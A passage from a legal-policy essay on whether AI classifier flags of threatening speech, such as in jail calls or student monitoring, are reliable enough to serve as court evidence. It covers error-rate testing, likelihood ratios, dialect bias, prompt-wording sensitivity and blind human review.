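The Justice Department told the committee that courts typically admit a record that a person and a program made together, such as a radiologist's signed report, because a person was involved in the final version. It warned that lawyers often could not work out afterwards which parts came from the machine. The department also relies on cross-examination and the existing rules. Its argument about human involvement is the best one available to companies such as Gaggle and LEO Technologies, which present human review as a main safeguard, because a reviewer can take responsibility for a conclusion and answer questions about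 it.

The argument works when the reviewer has already formed an independent opinion. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer finished his report on an allegedly defective tool and then used ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge saw "little risk" in that. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot the same question several times, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

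People who review flags usually see the machine's conclusion first. *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio* (French and Fraser, 2018) warns that a transcript can prime even people who reject it. In one case the police transcript had "shot a man to kill" where expert analysis found "showed the man the ticket". French had testified in favour of police transcripts in the 1990s, but changed his mind after seeing police give courts transcripts with incriminating errors. Harrington and colleagues add that when software also writes a summary, the reviewer may check only the summary.

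Supporters of human review can answer this objection by having reviewers interpret the words themselves before they see the machine's conclusion. Such review can produce evidence of its own. Neither Gaggle nor LEO says its reviewers work this way.

### Leaving it to the jury

Jon Polenberg, a lawyer who opposed Rule 707, objected that it would require a judge to find evidence reliable before jurors could hear it. He would treat reliability mainly as a question of how much weight the evidence deserves. Jurors already weigh testimony from liars and mistaken eyewitnesses, and a federal judge generally can't exclude ordinary testimony just because the judge doesn't believe it.

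Jurors are used to judging whether a person is lying, but few have dealt with a classifier whose error rate varies with dialect. Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that jurors may miss a program's errors because it looks objective and its workings are secret. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups machine output with information conveyed by animals, as evidence whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. A judge's warning may not help much. French and Fraser call it unrealistic to tell jurors to use a transcript only as an aid, because jurors can obey and still be misled.

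Welton (2024), a law student writing in the Stanford Law Review, rejects some judges' view that defendants cannot practically confront a machine. Roth (2017) suggests that the defence could rerun the program with different inputs before trial and obtain its earlier outputs. Jurors might then learn that the program had also labelled six of the defendant's harmless calls as murder plans.

That would give jurors something to weigh, but only if the defence has access to the program and someone who can test it. LCJ asked the committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

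### Admitting it after testing

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group that advised President Obama, reviewed forensic methods such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison. It concluded that a method is valid only if researchers have tested it on samples whose true source they know and measured how often it is wrong, and that an examiner's experience can't replace such tests. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison on this basis, but calculated that false matches could occur as often as once in 306 comparisons based on one study, and once in 18 based on another. It found that bite-mark comparison did not meet the standard.

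Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman take a similar view of AI evidence, and so does the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The Innocence Project would also require an expert who can explain the system's design and errors.

Two law professors, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, argue that a judge must be able to follow how a system reached its conclusion, even if the system scores well on tests. One image classifier learned to identify horses from a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse photographs. A threat detector could likewise learn to recognise a prison wing or a dialect instead of threats.

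Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, who wrote a guide to generative AI as evidence, answer with a question from the AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in a plane that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of its safety, or in one that has completed 100 safe flights. The horse classifier is an argument for better tests, because testing it on photographs from another source would have exposed the fault. The draft committee note in Furman's report also accepts that studies showing a low error rate can make up for a process nobody can explain.

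Testing is the most defensible condition, because the other approaches also need it. Police need to know how often a lead is wrong, and jurors can't weigh a label without knowing its error rate. But as of 2025, Feigenson and Carney had found no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy the *Daubert* standard, and testing an interpretation of intent is harder than testing a fingerprint examiner.

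### What a flag proves by itself

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag supports the claim that a message is a threat:

likelihood ratio = probability of a flag if the message is a threat ÷ probability of a flag if it is harmless

For the classifier in the earlier example, which catches 95 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the ratio is 95. A ratio of 1 would make the flag worthless, because harmless messages would set it off as often as threats do. The ratio changes the odds by simple multiplication:

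odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

If one message in 10,000 is a real threat, the odds that a given message is a threat are 1 to 9,999 before it is flagged. A flag that multiplies those odds by 95 raises them to 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105.

Suppose one message in 10,000 is a threat, and a court wants the flag alone to establish a 90 percent probability, or odds of 9 to 1, that a message is one. The flag's likelihood ratio would have to be 9 × 9,999, or nearly 90,000. A classifier that caught 95 percent of threats could then wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 95,000.

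Only a very large test could show a false-alarm rate that low. If the rate is *p*, the chance that a classifier gets through *n* harmless messages without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. So if a test of *n* harmless messages produces no false alarms, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The classifier would therefore have to handle roughly 284,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. If it made one, the test would need about 449,000 messages.

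Labelling 284,000 items at one a minute would take one person more than two working years. A company as large as Gaggle can label that many, but its labels are only its reviewers' opinions, and labels from a reviewer who makes one mistake in a thousand can't establish an error rate of one in 95,000.

### How other evidence changes the starting odds

Investigators usually know more than the flagged words. For example, they may know that the caller is a man in jail, phoning the partner he is accused of beating. If one in 20 such calls contained a real threat (an invented figure), the odds of a threat would be 1 to 19 before the flag. A flag that is 95 times as likely on a call with a real threat as on one without would raise those odds to 5 to 1.

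To reach 9 to 1 on such calls, the ratio would need to be only 171, which means wrongly flagging at most one harmless call in 180. A test could show this with about 540 harmless calls of the same kind and no mistakes. Arguments between couples probably set off more false alarms than calls about dinner, so a ratio measured on ordinary calls would overstate how strong the flag is as evidence here.

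Further evidence can also multiply the odds. A witness's account that was ten times as probable if the threat was real as if it was not would raise them from 5:1 to 50:1. Multiplying works only when each item adds new information. A reviewer who agrees with the flag after seeing it adds little, and so does a second program that learned from the same labels. Investigators also must not count the man's record twice, once to set the starting odds and again as confirmation.

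All these odds concern whether the words convey a threat, not whether the speaker will act.

### What a test must resemble

PCAST wanted people with no stake in the result to set the test design in advance and run the tests on samples that represent real casework. It also wanted more than one group to repeat the work. For software that interprets speech, representative samples must match the casework in sound quality, speakers' dialect and age, and type of talk.

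A program's accuracy on studio recordings is a poor guide to its accuracy on calls from a noisy jail corridor. A program that does well on adults' emails may take a 13-year-old's exaggeration literally. Someone writing a crime story with a chatbot may use the same violent words as someone planning a crime, so tests of programs that chatbot companies use must include plenty of fiction. In *Washington v. Puloka*, a state court excluded AI output because the tool was not designed for the party's proposed use.

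Developers should also report errors for each group, because an average can hide a serious difference. In an invented example, a test contains 9,000 harmless calls in mainstream English and 1,000 in African American English (AAE), and the program catches 95 percent of threats in both varieties.

| | Mainstream English | AAE | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
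| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 190 | 17 | 95 |
| Odds after a flag, if one call in 20 is a threat | 10 to 1 | slightly less than even | 5 to 1 |

A company could truthfully advertise the 1 percent figure. But a court that relied on it would treat a flag on an AAE speaker as 5 to 1 odds that the words were harmful, when they were more likely than not harmless. The test also needs enough calls from each group, so the earlier example would require 540 calls for each dialect.

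### When people disagree about the right answer

Researchers who test fingerprint examiners know who left each print because they collected the prints themselves. French and Fraser note that there is no such "ground truth" for an unclear recording in a real case. Intent is even harder to establish, because the right label depends on what the software is supposed to detect.

The best available judges of whether words convey a threat are a panel of people who know the speaker's dialect and have the whole conversation. To find out what a speaker meant, researchers could ask people to state their purpose before they write to a friend, although those messages would be less natural than real ones. To label a speaker as planning to act, researchers need evidence outside the words, such as a weapon or a journey to the target's home.

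Panels will disagree about what a speaker meant. If six of ten people hear a threat and four hear a joke, a test that records only "threat" discards the most useful fact about the message. It would be better to record the split and reward a program for reporting it. In court, such a split would itself be a reason for doubt when the words are the only evidence.

Dropping the disputed messages from a test would make the software look better than it is, because only the easy ones would remain. A careful report would state how often two separate panels agree, because no one can show that a program is more accurate than the labels used to test it.

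### Asking the question another way

A language model's answer can also depend on how someone words the question. Most of the evidence comes from the interpretation of legal texts, which some American judges have tried with chatbots. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whether ordinary words in legal texts covered particular facts. Changing the question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers matched people's judgments only weakly to moderately. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Jonathan Choi, 2025) reported that answers were highly sensitive to wording and to the choice of model. In 2026 the New York City Bar Association asked the rules committee whether courts would treat a model as inherently unreliable if it answered the same prompt differently each time.

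These studies did not test threats, and newer models may be more consistent. But an investigator can reword a question about a jail call, from "Is this a threat?" to "Does he mean to hurt her?" or "Could he be joking?", until the model gives the expected answer. Suppose an investigator tries five wordings, each of which wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless calls, and counts a call as a threat if any wording flags it. If the errors were independent, about 4.9 percent of harmless calls would be flagged, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 95 to at most about 20.

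A test result applies only to the exact model version, instructions and settings that the testers used. A court should want the wording of the instructions fixed before anyone runs the call through the program, and it should also want the results from several reasonable alternative wordings. If the label changes with the wording, the program has not given a dependable interpretation. A consistent answer can still be wrong, as when all 19 of Törnberg's models judged messages in African American English angrier.

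### Different standards for different consequences

The accuracy needed depends on what happens to the speaker. In 1982 the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff published a survey in which federal judges expressed legal standards as percentages. Courts have not adopted these numbers, and the Supreme Court has declined to put one on probable cause, but they are a rough guide. The table uses rounded averages from that survey, except for the counsellor's 1 percent, which is an assumption. It shows the likelihood ratio a flag would need if it were the only evidence.

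| Consequence | Legal standard | Probability | Ratio needed if 1 message in 10,000 is a threat | Ratio needed if 1 in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a counsellor | none | 1% | about 100 | no flag needed |
| Police search of a home | probable cause | 45% | about 8,200 | about 16 |
| Detention before a federal trial as a danger to others | clear and convincing evidence | 75% | about 30,000 | 57 |
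| Conviction | beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | about 90,000 | 171 |

A flag from a classifier with a ratio of 95 is nearly enough to justify a conversation, even when the classifier screens everyone. A school could reasonably act on such a flag after a person has read the surrounding messages, because a kind conversation does little harm to a student who was joking. This holds only if the flag leads to nothing more than a conversation. In Polk County, Florida, alerts led to involuntary examinations, and under Tennessee's law, reports of threats went to the police. If a flag can lead to custody without anyone making a new decision, the flag should meet the standard for custody.

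According to the table, a flag alone seems enough to justify a search when one call in 20 is a threat, but police can rarely supply evidence for that starting rate. A judge asked for a warrant should know the program's error rate for similar speakers and expect some evidence beyond the words themselves, such as a recent gun purchase or an earlier report from the person threatened.

Before officials detain anyone for more than a few hours, a person who speaks the language or dialect should examine the original words, and the speaker should have a chance to explain them. Those two steps would have cleared up the misunderstandings over the Palestinian building worker's greeting and the Illinois student teacher's joke. Emergencies may justify stopping someone first, but officials can do both checks the same day.

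For a conviction, a program's label should not count as evidence of intent. Even a ratio of 171 for detecting threats would not show that the speaker knew how others might take the words, which the prosecution must prove under *Counterman*. The jury can have the recording, the rest of the conversation and whatever investigators found by following the lead. If an expert explains how a program was validated, it might still help with a narrower question, such as whether people in a particular gang use "window" to mean a drug.

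### Keeping the recording and reviewing it blind

All of these checks require the original audio or typed messages. An agency that acts on a flag should keep them, including both sides of the conversation and what came before and after the flagged words. If the agency has deleted the words the machine interpreted, a court should refuse the interpretation unless the defence is relying on it.

The defence also needs to know how the program produced the flag. Robert Thies, a lawyer who supports Rule 707, gave the committee a practical list that includes the system's version, its settings and thresholds, who ran it and when, and any changes made to the output. The list should also cover every wording the investigators tried and the defendant's other conversations that the program classified as harmless. The New York City Bar Association wants the federal rules on pretrial disclosure amended to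 cover inferences made by machines.

Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets. Grimm and Grossman answer that a judge can usually let the defence examine the system under a confidentiality order, and that a party should not use a program as evidence while refusing to let the other side test it.

Reviewers should not know which words the software flagged. An agency could mix the flagged call with nine unflagged calls from the same jail and ask a reviewer to write down what each speaker meant. If the reviewer picks out the same call, the agreement counts as new evidence, because the reviewer reached it without seeing the flag. The reviewer should be independent of the investigation and know the speaker's dialect. French and Fraser propose similar independence for transcribers, who would work in the public service but separately from the detectives on the case. Detectives could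 still supply names and facts after the transcribers' first attempt.
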